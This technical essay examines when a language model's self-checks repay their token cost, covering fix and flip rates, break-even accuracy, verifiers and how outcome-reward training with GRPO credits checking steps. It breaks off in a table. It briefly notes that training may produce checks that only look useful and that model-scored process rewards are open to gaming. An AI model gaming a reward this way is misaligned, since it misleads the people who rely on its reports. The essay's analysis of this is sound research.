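# Trade-offs between self-verification and output quality in language model inference

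## Tokens, context windows and the ways a model checks its own work

In self-verification, a language model checks its own answer or a step towards it. The model may redo a sum, reread a finished solution for mistakes, compare several solutions to the same problem, or run a program and look at the result. All of this uses tokens, the units of text (often part of a word) that a model reads and writes and by which providers charge. The model could instead use those tokens to work further on the problem, make a fresh attempt or write out the answer. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues point out in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) that searching, verifying and revising use up part of the budget they are meant to help the model use well.

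Does a check improve the output enough to justify the tokens it uses, especially when tokens are scarce? And does training that rewards only correct final answers teach a model to check usefully, to skip checking, or to produce checks that look useful but aren't?

### How a model spends tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it and runs the model again. For a question $q$ and an output of $l$ tokens $o_1, \dots, o_l$, the probability of the whole output is a product of these steps:

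$$p(o \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes how reasoning models divide their output in two. The model first writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working, and ends it with a marker. Then it writes the answer, whose tokens depend on both the question and the trace. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, a check inside the trace can improve the answer, and an uncorrected mistake can make it worse.

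Every new token requires a full pass through the model. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, estimates that this takes about two operations per parameter (a number the model learns in training), or 140 billion operations per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B. The hardware must also store a record of each token in the context, about 0.33 megabytes each for that model, and reread the whole record at every step, so later tokens take more work than earlier ones. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that one more token takes roughly $12d^2 + 2nd$ operations per layer, where $d$ is the width of the model and $n$ is the number of tokens already in the context. The two terms are equal at $n = 6d$, or about 49,000 tokens for a model as wide as Llama-3-70B. A recheck at the end of a very long trace therefore takes noticeably more computation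 than the same recheck near the start.

Customers mostly pay a flat price per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's leading model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50. Output tokens therefore cost five times as much as input tokens. Reasoning is billed as output, and Anthropic charges for it even when the customer never sees the text. At $40 per million tokens, a 25,000-token reasoning trace costs $1.

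The context window is the most tokens a model can hold at once, and the prompt, the reasoning and the answer share it. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models, with at most 128,000 tokens of output in one request. For a single short problem, the output limit or the cost will usually constrain the model long before the window does. The window matters more in long tasks. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default, so a check written many turns ago still takes up room. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot", so adding tokens can reduce accuracy even when the window has plenty of space left.

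### One problem, four checks

Running crepe paper around the edge of a rectangle that measures 20 feet by 15 feet takes 70 feet, the perimeter. A model that multiplies the sides instead gets 300, the area. These numbers come from a word problem in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), where Palandye, Glick and Kaul got both answers from one small model, depending on how they had trained it. For scale, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured an average of 235 tokens per solution to problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems.

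The model can catch the mistake inside the trace. After writing 20 × 15 = 300, it can note that the paper runs along the edge, so the question is about a perimeter, and compute 2 × (20 + 15) = 70. This takes perhaps a few dozen output tokens and no new prompt, since the problem and the earlier steps are already in the context. The recheck uses tokens that could otherwise have gone to more reasoning or to the answer under the same limit. If the tokens run out first, the response is truncated, often before it has given an answer, and even a correct recheck is then of no use.

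A system can also let the model finish, then send the problem and the solution back to it in a new call. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tried three prompts for this in *Think Again or Think Longer?*. The first told the model to continue from the attempt and check every operation. The second told it to find the earliest concrete error and recalculate from there, or to state that there was none. The third told it to run at least two checks suited to the answer, such as testing its units or substituting it back into the problem, and to keep the answer if the checks passed. Testing the units would catch the crepe-paper mistake, since feet times feet gives square feet. The new call uses input tokens to reread the problem and the attempt, and output tokens to write the review. Those tokens could instead be used for a longer first attempt.

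Self-correction means revising an answer after checking it, and researchers call it intrinsic when the model has no outside information to use. Checking the answer in a new call does not add any. In some of the failures that Dip and colleagues found in their logs, the model used the same wrong derivation in both its first attempt and its review. A model that misreads the crepe-paper question as being about area may well misread it the same way when reviewing its answer.

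Sampling several answers offers a way around this, but it uses more tokens. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model can answer 300 on one run and 70 on the next. Self-consistency, or majority voting, means sampling several answers and returning the most common one, so 70, 300 and 70 would give 70. Agreement between the answers takes the place of a written check. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, voting over three samples took 831 tokens per problem. If the model misreads the question in most of the samples, the vote returns the wrong answer, 300.

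Best-of-N replaces the vote with a verifier, which scores each of N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, divides verifiers into symbolic ones (an answer checker, a compiler, a set of tests), learned ones, and hybrids of the two. A generative verifier is a learned one that writes out reasoning about a solution before judging it right or wrong. Its verdict on a single answer can be as long as a solution, in which case each verdict uses tokens that could have gone to another attempt.

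Finally, the model can run an outside tool. For example, it can write a one-line program to compute 2 × (20 + 15), which returns 70. The model uses output tokens to write the program and input tokens to read the result, but the calculation uses none. The description of the tool also takes up some of the context window. For long calculations, this often takes fewer tokens than doing the arithmetic in prose. However, the tool only runs the calculation it is given. If the model misreads the problem and enters 20 × 15, the tool will correctly return 300, but the answer to the problem will still be wrong. Tools help more when they test whether the answer meets the problem's requirements, as a good set of tests does for computer code.

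In any of these forms, a check is confirmatory if it leaves the result unchanged and corrective if it turns a wrong result into a right one. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that a check corrects. A check can also turn a right answer wrong, and the flip rate is the share of right answers for which this happens. Dip and colleagues instead divide both counts by the total number of problems. If a model gets 10 problems in 100 wrong and a check corrects 4 of them, their figure is 4%, while the fix rate as defined here is 40%.

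### Token limits and tokens used

A token budget is the number of tokens that a system allows for one problem, over one call or several. The limit an engineer sets is different from the number of tokens the model uses. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a setting that caps reasoning and answer tokens together, and a usage report that gives the number of reasoning tokens used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If a response reaches the cap during the reasoning, the customer pays for it but gets no visible answer. The guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with.

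A higher token limit can reduce token use. The model that Dip and colleagues tested used an average of 1,180 tokens per GSM8K problem with a limit of 4,096. With a limit of 8,192, it used 1,157, because fewer responses reached the limit and needed an extra call to extract an answer.

*BOSS* (2026), a method for reasoning under a hard budget, makes use of both numbers. Every call, whether it generates an answer or compares answers, draws on one account that includes prompt tokens. Let $B$ be the budget, $C$ the tokens used so far, $|p|$ the length of the next prompt and $L$ the most that the next call may write. The call goes ahead only if

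$$C + |p| + L \le B,$$

and the system then charges what the call really used. Suppose that the budget is 1,000 tokens, the crepe-paper prompt takes 60 and the first solution 235, so that $C = 295$. A fresh attempt with a cap of 600 could bring the total to 955 at worst, and may start. A review must read the problem, the solution and, say, 75 tokens of instructions, 370 in all. Even with a cap of only 400 it could bring the total to 1,065, and may not.

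A fair test of a check gives the competing methods the same number of tokens, including those spent on checking. Counting only the review's tokens understates the total because it leaves out the first attempt, which the review depends on. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of the resources a method uses. Dip and colleagues note that they omit waiting time, memory, energy and pricing. At current prices, a review with a long input and a short output costs less than its token count suggests.

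### What counts as quality

Output quality here mainly means accuracy, the share of problems a model answers correctly. As in *BOSS*, a response counts as wrong if a program cannot extract an answer from it. This rule matters a good deal when checks cause a response to be truncated.

When a model may decline to answer, precision also matters. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right. A model that answers 80 problems out of 100 and gets 72 right has an accuracy of 72% and a precision of 90%. Checking can raise precision but lower accuracy, because a model that withholds every doubtful answer gives fewer wrong answers but also loses some right ones.

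A check can also cover the soundness of the reasoning. Palandye and colleagues treat a trace as valid only if it has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. They note that an invalid trace can still end in a correct answer. For example, a model might add 20 and 15, assume without justification that the job needs two rolls of paper, and arrive at 70.

### Rewards in training

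In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Palandye and colleagues gave a numerical answer 1 if it was within $10^{-5}$ of the correct one and 0 otherwise. A response therefore earns 1 whether it gets 70 at once, writes 300 and then corrects it, or gets 70 and rechecks it three times. The response with the imaginary rolls of paper also earns 1. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine outcome and process rewards, describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to game when the marking is trustworthy, but sparse because they carry no direct information about which steps helped.

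A process reward scores individual reasoning steps. Palandye and colleagues calculated theirs as the share of a model's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than one and a half times as long as the reference. A sensible recheck that does not appear in the reference solution therefore counts as an unmatched step and lowers the score. Other process rewards often use a trained model to score the steps, and *VeriGate* warns that such a model can be biased and open to gaming.

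Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers that a program can mark. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, this reward is less noisy than human ratings, but correct answers may be rare, and the method applies only where answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and coding. The survey adds that even there, the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. A verifiable reward can be given for the steps of a solution (a process reward) or for its final answer (an outcome reward). Most RLVR work rewards only the final answer, according to Palandye and colleagues, who train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same problem.

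### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show how high the fix rate and how low the flip rate must be for a check to be worth a given number of tokens. It can also show which behavior a reward favors, if the theory's assumptions about training hold. The rates themselves must be measured by experiment, for a particular model, task and token budget. Experiments can also isolate a check's effect by adding or removing the check while holding total tokens fixed, though the result may not carry over to a stronger model or a larger token budget.

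By observing reasoning traces and working agents, researchers can measure how often models check their work when no experimenter has arranged the behavior, and how often the answer then changes. It is harder to determine what a model would have answered without the check. When a trace contains many checks that confirm the answer, they may have been a waste of tokens because the model was right all along, or they may have been capable of catching a mistake if there had been one.

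## Theory: when a check raises accuracy enough to repay its tokens

Whether a check raises accuracy depends on how often the model was already right, as well as on the quality of the check, because it can help only on problems the model got wrong and do harm only on those it got right.

### The break-even accuracy

Let $p$ be the model's accuracy before the check, $r$ the fix rate and $f$ the flip rate. A share $1-f$ of the right answers survive, and a share $r$ of the wrong answers become right. Accuracy after the check is

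$$p' = p(1-f) + (1-p)r,$$

so the change is $(1-p)r - pf$, which is positive exactly when

$$p < \frac{r}{r+f}.$$

A check with $r = 0.10$ and $f = 0.05$ has a break-even accuracy of 67%. On 100 problems, a model with 60% accuracy gets 40 wrong and 60 right. The check fixes 4 of the wrong answers and flips 3 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 1 point. A model with 90% accuracy gets 10 wrong and 90 right. The same check fixes 1 wrong answer and flips 4.5 right ones on average, so accuracy falls by 3.5 points.

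*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states that a check raises accuracy only if its fix rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) exceeds its flip rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong) multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy before the check. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a check that flips more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

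Results from two older models illustrate the formula. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models each GSM8K question twice and compared the answers. Llama3-8B, a small open model, corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and made 8.3% of its right ones wrong, for a break-even accuracy of 84%. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% and made only 3.2% wrong, for a slightly higher break-even of 88%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it started above that level.

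The wording of the prompt affects both rates. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama3-8B to look for errors, the fix rate rose by 3 points to 47.9%, but the flip rate rose to 22.3%. This lowers the break-even accuracy to 68%, below the model's own accuracy, so by the formula a 7-point gain in accuracy becomes a loss of about 2 points.

Accuracy before and after a check is not enough to calculate the two rates. Reitich reexamines a published experiment in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 problems right before self-correction and 183 after. The model may have fixed none of its 9 wrong answers and changed 8 right answers to wrong ones, or fixed all 9 and changed 17, so the fix rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

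Checking only hard problems is risky, even though the formula might suggest it because the model is often wrong on them, since the fix and flip rates also change with difficulty. Reitich had a second model choose between two candidate answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems, and sorted the problems by the number of sentences in the question. On the shortest questions, where initial accuracy was 78%, the second model's choices raised accuracy by 2.6 points. On the longest, where initial accuracy was 54%, they lowered it by 2.2 points, because the fix rate was lower and the flip rate higher. Reitich picked sentence count after looking at six features, so this result is only suggestive.

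A fix rate can be low because the check misses wrong answers or because the model fails to repair the ones it catches. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore splits the fix rate into the share of wrong answers that the check catches and the share of those that the model then repairs. It likewise splits the flip rate into the share of correct answers that the check wrongly flags and the share of those that the model then makes wrong. Even perfect detection can leave most errors unrepaired. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told whenever their answer was wrong. The best, DeepSeek-R1, repaired 41.3% of those answers, and the two weakest repaired about 17%. Random reshuffling would have repaired 33.3%.

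### Repeated checks

If one check gains a point, it is natural to try another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens when a model keeps checking its latest answer with the same fix and flip rates every time. With $p_t$ for the accuracy after $t$ checks,

$$p_t = (1-f)\,p_{t-1} + r\,(1-p_{t-1}).$$

Accuracy stops changing when $p_t = p_{t-1}$, which happens at $p^* = r/(r+f)$, the break-even accuracy. The solution of the recursion is

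$$p_t = p^* - (1-r-f)^t\,(p^* - p_0).$$

With $r = 0.10$ and $f = 0.05$, each check closes 15% of the gap between the model's accuracy and $p^*$, which is 67%. A model that starts at 60% reaches 61.0% after one check, 61.9% after two and 65.4% after ten. A model that starts at 90% falls to 86.5%, 83.5% and 71.3% after the same numbers of checks. Yang and colleagues call $p^*$ an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it.

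Under these assumptions, the accuracy gain from each check is 15% smaller than from the one before, while the check uses about as many tokens. If the first check does not gain enough to justify its tokens, the later ones will not either. A perfect outside verifier protects every right answer, so the flip rate is zero and the limit $p^*$ rises to 100%. Accuracy then keeps climbing as long as the model has some chance of fixing each error, but each check still gains less than the one before because fewer wrong answers are left to fix.

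Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across eight models and eight datasets. The theory requires the rates to stay constant, which is reasonable for a single problem in their set-up because the model sees only its latest answer. It is more doubtful for a whole set of problems. Suppose that half of the wrong answers have a 20% chance of being fixed and the other half have none. The first check fixes 10% of the wrong answers. The unfixable ones then make up a larger share of those left, so a second check fixes only 8.9%, assuming no right answers become wrong.

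*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of models repairing their own programs, also found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, which tested up to five passes, the gain was close to zero after the first, a much faster decline than 15% per check. Reitich chained two different operations and multiplied their rates to predict the final accuracy. With one pair of rates per operation for all problems, the prediction was off by 12 points on systems of two linear equations. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut that error to under 2 points. The recursion is probably best used to forecast accuracy on one kind of problem at a time.

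### Checks on single steps

A model can also check each step before it takes the next one. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple version of this. A problem takes $n$ steps, and the model proposes a correct step with probability $\mu$. A checker rejects a fraction $e_-$ of the correct steps and accepts a fraction $e_+$ of the wrong ones. When the checker rejects a step, the model draws a new one from the same position. Once the checker accepts a wrong step, the model can no longer reach the correct answer.

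Without checks, accuracy is $\mu^n$. With checks and unlimited retries, it is

$$\left(\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}\right)^{n},$$

where the fraction is the chance that an accepted step is right. Theorem 1 of the paper covers the case where $\mu$, $e_-$ and $e_+$ all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Given unlimited computation, accuracy with checks is at least as high as without them if and only if $e_- + e_+ \le 1$, and it is strictly higher if the sum is below 1. Put another way, the checker has to accept right steps more often than it accepts wrong ones. A checker that accepts 60% of right steps and 50% of wrong ones already helps a little.

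Suppose a step is right 90% of the time, and the checker rejects 10% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It accepts 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84 of all attempts, and 0.81/0.84, or 96.4%, of the accepted steps are right. If the model retries each rejected step until the checker accepts one, the chance that ten steps are all right rises from 35% to about 70%. Each accepted step takes 1/0.84, or about 1.19, attempts on average, so the ten steps take about 12 attempts and 12 checks.

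The model's own accuracy has dropped out of this condition, although it decided everything in the break-even formula. The reason is that the model draws a new step where a reviewer would rewrite the old one. Consider a single check followed by at most one redraw, which is right with probability $\mu$ whatever came before. The fix rate is $(1-e_+)\mu$ and the flip rate is $e_-(1-\mu)$. The change in accuracy is then

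$$(1-\mu)(1-e_+)\mu - \mu\, e_-(1-\mu) = \mu(1-\mu)(1 - e_- - e_+),$$

which is positive at any accuracy if the two error rates sum to less than 1. When a strong model throws away a right step by mistake, it will probably produce another right one. The false alarm mostly costs tokens. A model that tries to repair a right answer has no such protection.

Those tokens matter once the budget is limited. Yu and colleagues show that the expected number of attempts in a successful solution is

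$$\frac{n}{(1-\mu)e_+ + \mu(1-e_-)},$$

which grows as the checker rejects more right steps and shrinks as it accepts more wrong ones. They conclude that false rejections are the worse error when computation is limited. Two poor checkers make the point, again with ten steps and $\mu = 0.9$. A strict one rejects 50% of right steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones. A lenient one rejects 10% and accepts 70%. With unlimited retries the strict checker does better, with 52% accuracy against 44%, but it needs about 21 attempts on average where the lenient one needs 11. If the system stops after 15 attempts and marks unfinished problems wrong, the strict checker lets the model finish only about 12% of problems, and accuracy falls to 6%. The lenient one still gives 43%. Yu and colleagues saw reinforcement learning push their small transformers towards leniency.

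### What else the tokens could do

Raising accuracy is not enough. A check is worth making only if it gains more per token than another attempt or a longer first solution would. Let $g$ be the accuracy that the best alternative would add for the same number of tokens. The check is the better use of them only if

$$r > \frac{pf + g}{1-p}.$$

With a flip rate of 5% and a model at 60% accuracy, a check raises accuracy only if its fix rate is above 7.5%. If the same tokens would gain 2 percentage points elsewhere, the fix rate must exceed 12.5% for the check to be the better use of them. At 90% accuracy, these thresholds are 45% and 65%.

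Majority voting is another way to use extra tokens to raise accuracy. If three independent samples are each right 60% of the time, at least two are right 64.8% of the time. At the 235 tokens per GSM8K solution mentioned earlier, the two extra samples take 470 tokens and gain 4.8 points, or about 1 point per 98 tokens. To use fewer tokens per point than voting, a check that gains 1 point would have to take fewer than 98 tokens, including any rereading of the problem and the solution. If each sample is right 90% of the time, voting raises accuracy to 97.2%, while the check with $r = 0.10$ and $f = 0.05$ lowers it. These figures overstate the gain from voting, since samples from the same model are rarely independent.

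When the check shares a token limit with the answer, it can also cause truncation. Suppose that checking makes 5% of responses run out of tokens before they give an answer, regardless of whether the answer would have been right. Truncating a response that would have been right counts as a flip, and truncation also prevents some fixes. In the running example, the flip rate rises from 5% to 9.75% and the fix rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. The break-even accuracy therefore falls from 67% to 49%, so the check now lowers the accuracy of the 60% model instead of raising it.

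*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) defines the value of a policy for revising answers as the share of problems it fixes, minus $\lambda$ times the share it changes from right to wrong, minus $\eta$ times the average resources used for revision. A $\lambda$ above 1 suits uses where losing a right answer is worse than leaving a wrong one. Zhang's experiments set $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, so they show which policies raise accuracy, but not which ones raise it enough to justify the resources they use.

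Zhang also considers a gate, a rule for deciding from the first answer whether to revise it. The model's uncertainty isn't enough to decide this, because a model can be unsure of an answer it can't fix. In exploratory results, a learned gate raised one model's accuracy on yes/no reading questions from 80.8% to 86.0%, while revising every answer lowered it to 72.3%. On a causal inference test, another model's gate left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have brought it to 83.7%.

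### When a cheap check is enough

A system can often choose between a quick score from a model, which takes few tokens, and a check that takes far more resources, such as a person's review or a full set of tests. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) examines when the second kind is worth using.

Suppose the weak check gives each answer a calibrated score $w$ between 0 and 1, meaning that 80% of answers that score 0.8 are right. Measure losses in units of the compute used by one strong check, and let $A$ be the loss from accepting a wrong answer and $B$ the loss from rejecting a right one. The expected loss is then $A(1-w)$ for accepting the answer, $Bw$ for rejecting it, and 1 for running the strong check, which Kiyani and colleagues assume is always right. The best policy is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss for each answer, so the system accepts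 when $w$ is above $1 - 1/A$, rejects when it is below $1/B$, and runs the strong check in between. With $A = 10$ and $B = 4$, it accepts above 0.9 and rejects below 0.25. If $A$ and $B$ are small enough, the two thresholds cross and the strong check is never worth running.

A low-compute check needs more than calibration to be useful. If a model is right 70% of the time, a check that always returns 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The check also needs what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that its scores often fall near 0 or 1. Otherwise, most answers go to the strong check.

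In practice the system has no calibrated score, so their algorithm adjusts both thresholds as it runs. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check, because wrong answers among them would otherwise go undetected. On small Sudoku puzzles, using the strong check at every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. The saving was smaller on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy was 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, against 63.5% with 2.8.

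These figures count only the strong checks and omit the tokens used by the weak ones, which the algorithm ran about five times per puzzle. That simplification is fair when the strong check is a person's time, but less so when both checks are model calls. A model's own long review also has a flip rate, so it cannot simply replace a strong check that is always right.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

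A common argument for self-verification is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, but how true this is depends on the problem. A finished Sudoku is clearly easier to check than to solve. The model only has to confirm that it kept the given digits and that no digit repeats in a row, column or block, whereas solving the puzzle can require guessing and backtracking. The product of two long numbers is little easier to check than to compute. Short tests such as checking the last digit catch some errors, but a full check without a calculator means doing the multiplication again.

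Yu and colleagues trained small transformers on Sudoku and multiplication. In one variant, the model could go back to an earlier step after several rejections in a row. In theory, this helps on long problems if the model gets enough attempts per step and the checker rejects steps more often from a wrong position than from a right one. Going back helped on Sudoku, where a wrong grid tends to break a visible rule eventually, but gave no advantage on multiplication, where a wrong partial sum looks like any other number.

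*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, similarly found that self-correction was effective where reliable outside feedback was available, and on some tasks unusually suited to it, such as those whose answers split into separate parts. It found no earlier work in which self-correction had succeeded on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model.

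Competition mathematics is a harder test of the claim, because it is hard to tell from a bare integer whether it is right. *The Self-Verification Cliff* used 86 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and drew eight samples per problem. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's eight samples was right on 54.7% of problems, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%. According to the paper, this recovered 36% of the possible gain, which implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time. The model's judgment therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points, but would have raised it by close to 20 if right answers were easy to recognize.

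Checking is therefore easier than solving on some tasks, but not in general. Theorem 1 doesn't require it to be easier, only that the checker do better than chance. The token budget does depend on checking being easier, because a check that amounts to solving the problem again uses as many tokens as a second attempt without producing another answer to compare with the first.

### Errors that recur

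All of the calculations with retries assume that each new attempt is an independent draw with the same chance of success, and this assumption is where they are most likely to fail. A model that is right on 90% of steps may have a 90% chance of success on every step, or it may always succeed on 90% of steps and always fail on the other 10%. In the second case, retrying a failed step does not help. The table compares three such models, using the same checker as before (10% of right steps rejected, 30% of wrong ones accepted) and assuming that the difficulty of each step is independent of the others.

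| How the 90% average arises | Ten-step accuracy without checks | With checks | Attempts per accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is right 90% of the time | 35% | 70% | 1.19 |
| 80% of steps are always right, 20% are right half the time | 35% | 60% | 1.22 |
| 90% of steps are always right, 10% are always wrong | 35% | 35% | 1.33 |

In the last row, the model uses the most tokens on retries and gains nothing, even though the checker is exactly as good as in the first row.

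Yu and colleagues deal with this in an appendix, where the chance of a right step falls and the chance of a false rejection rises after each failed attempt. Let $k$ be the smallest ratio between the chances of accepting a right step on one attempt and on the attempt before. With $\mu$ and $e_-$ taken at the first attempt and $e_+$ at its highest, checks are then sure to help if

$$\frac{e_-}{k(1-\mu)} + e_+ < 1.$$

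This condition is much stricter than the one in Theorem 1. If a model is right on 90% of steps and a checker accepts 30% of wrong ones, the checker must reject fewer than 7% of right steps when $k = 1$, and fewer than 3.5% when $k = 0.5$. The checker in the example rejects 10%, so it does not meet the condition and is not guaranteed to help. It may still help, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

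A retry may also be less likely to succeed when the failed attempt stays in the context, as it does in an ordinary reasoning trace. Yu and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, removes rejected steps. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models were less likely to get the next part of an answer right when more of the earlier parts were wrong. This held on most of its tasks, with code an exception, and reasoning models showed the same effect.

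The checker can also make the same errors as the solver. The formula depends on the share of the model's own wrong steps that the checker accepts, which can be far higher than the share it accepts of mistakes from other sources. In Dip and colleagues' logs, for example, a model repeated the same wrong derivation when it reviewed its work. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests that this happens because the signal that led the model to choose an answer is strongest for that answer, so it cannot show that the answer is wrong. A useful self-check therefore needs a second source of information. The paper reports one in the models it studied, an internal measure of confidence, separate from the token probabilities, that predicted which errors the models could correct.

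*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested had a related blind spot. They corrected errors presented as someone else's but not the same errors in their own output. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. Much of the blind spot in those models came from failing to start a check.

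## Theory: what a reward for correct final answers pays for

A model's training rewards partly determine whether it starts to check its work and what it does with the result. Most reasoning models were rewarded only for a correct final answer.

### The outcome objective

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, $q$ a training question and $o$ the model's response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the quantity that training tries to maximize as

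$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q, o)],$$

where the reward $R$ is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't. With this reward, $J$ is simply the model's accuracy on the training questions. A check therefore earns exactly the accuracy it adds, $(1-p)r - pf$ in the earlier notation. For the example check ($r = 0.10$, $f = 0.05$), that is a gain of 1 point at 60% accuracy and a loss of 3.5 points at 90%.

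Nothing else about the check affects the reward. Suppose a model answers 300 to the crepe-paper question, writes that something seems wrong because feet times feet gives square feet, and leaves the answer unchanged. A reader would want that warning, but the response gets a reward of 0, the same as a confident 300. A response that reaches 70 and sets out its units so that a person can audit the solution in seconds gets 1, the same as 70 with no working.

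A check that confirms an answer does not increase the reward for that response, but a habit of checking can still earn reward by correcting errors in other responses. If a model checks 100 answers and corrects 4, it usually could not have known in advance which 4 needed correcting, so it had to check the other 96 as well.

### How GRPO assigns credit

The objective describes an average over many responses. A training algorithm has to work from a few samples, and it must decide which tokens in each response deserve credit. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and gives response $i$ the advantage

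$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token in the response receives this same number. The update makes each token more probable in its context if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows that when $k$ of $N$ responses are right, the advantage is $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ for a right response and $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$ for a wrong one. With six right out of eight, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73.

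Suppose one of the six right responses computes 2 × (20 + 15) = 70 and then rechecks it three times. The tokens in the rechecks get +0.58, the same as the tokens in the decisive step. If one of the wrong responses includes a sensible check of the units but makes an error later, the check and the error both get −1.73.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this even split reduces a sequence of decisions to a single decision, the choice of a whole response. They compared GRPO with a simpler procedure that samples responses, grades them, and makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less so, with equal weights. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with the simpler procedure and 92.1% with GRPO, while DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 83.7% with the simpler procedure and 82.4% with GRPO. The even split remains standard in RLVR, according to *Where Hindsight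 Credit Can Reside* (2026).

This does not mean that GRPO systematically teaches useless checks. If three of the six right responses and one of the two wrong ones contain such a check, the advantages of those four responses sum to 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, or about zero. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove in an appendix that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the token chosen. This holds because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1. By the same algebra, if the model is equally likely to be right whether or not it starts a check, the average push towards checking is zero.

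Individual groups are noisier than the average. If the useless check appears in four right responses and one wrong one, their advantages sum to +0.58, and the update favors checking by chance. When all eight responses are right, every advantage is zero, so the update provides no information about the checks. A model can therefore keep making useless checks on problems it always solves, because the outcome reward does not discourage them.

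Several recent methods try to divide the credit more finely. *ProbePO* (2026) redistributes it using estimates of the expected reward at points inside a response. In one correct response, the three segments received +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72, whereas GRPO would have given all three the same positive value. These estimates are noisy, and in a larger pooled sample the middle segment's value was only −0.10. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses fewer resources. It shifts credit in correct responses towards tokens where the model's top two choices were close. But a model can be undecided about writing "Wait" even when the check that follows is useless. In theorem proving, the proof checker Lean can mark each step, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) found that outcome and step rewards together worked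 better than either alone.

### Why training can favor long wrong answers

The cancellation above assumes that each token counts equally, and in standard GRPO it doesn't. Leaving out a clipping rule that limits the size of each update, the algorithm maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t} \rho_{i,t},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$ of that response, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. Dividing by the length gives each token a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$. For the group with six right responses out of eight, the weights are as follows.

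| Response | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no recheck | 200 | +0.58 | +0.0029 |
| Right, useless recheck | 400 | +0.58 | +0.0014 |
| Wrong, no recheck | 200 | −1.73 | −0.0087 |
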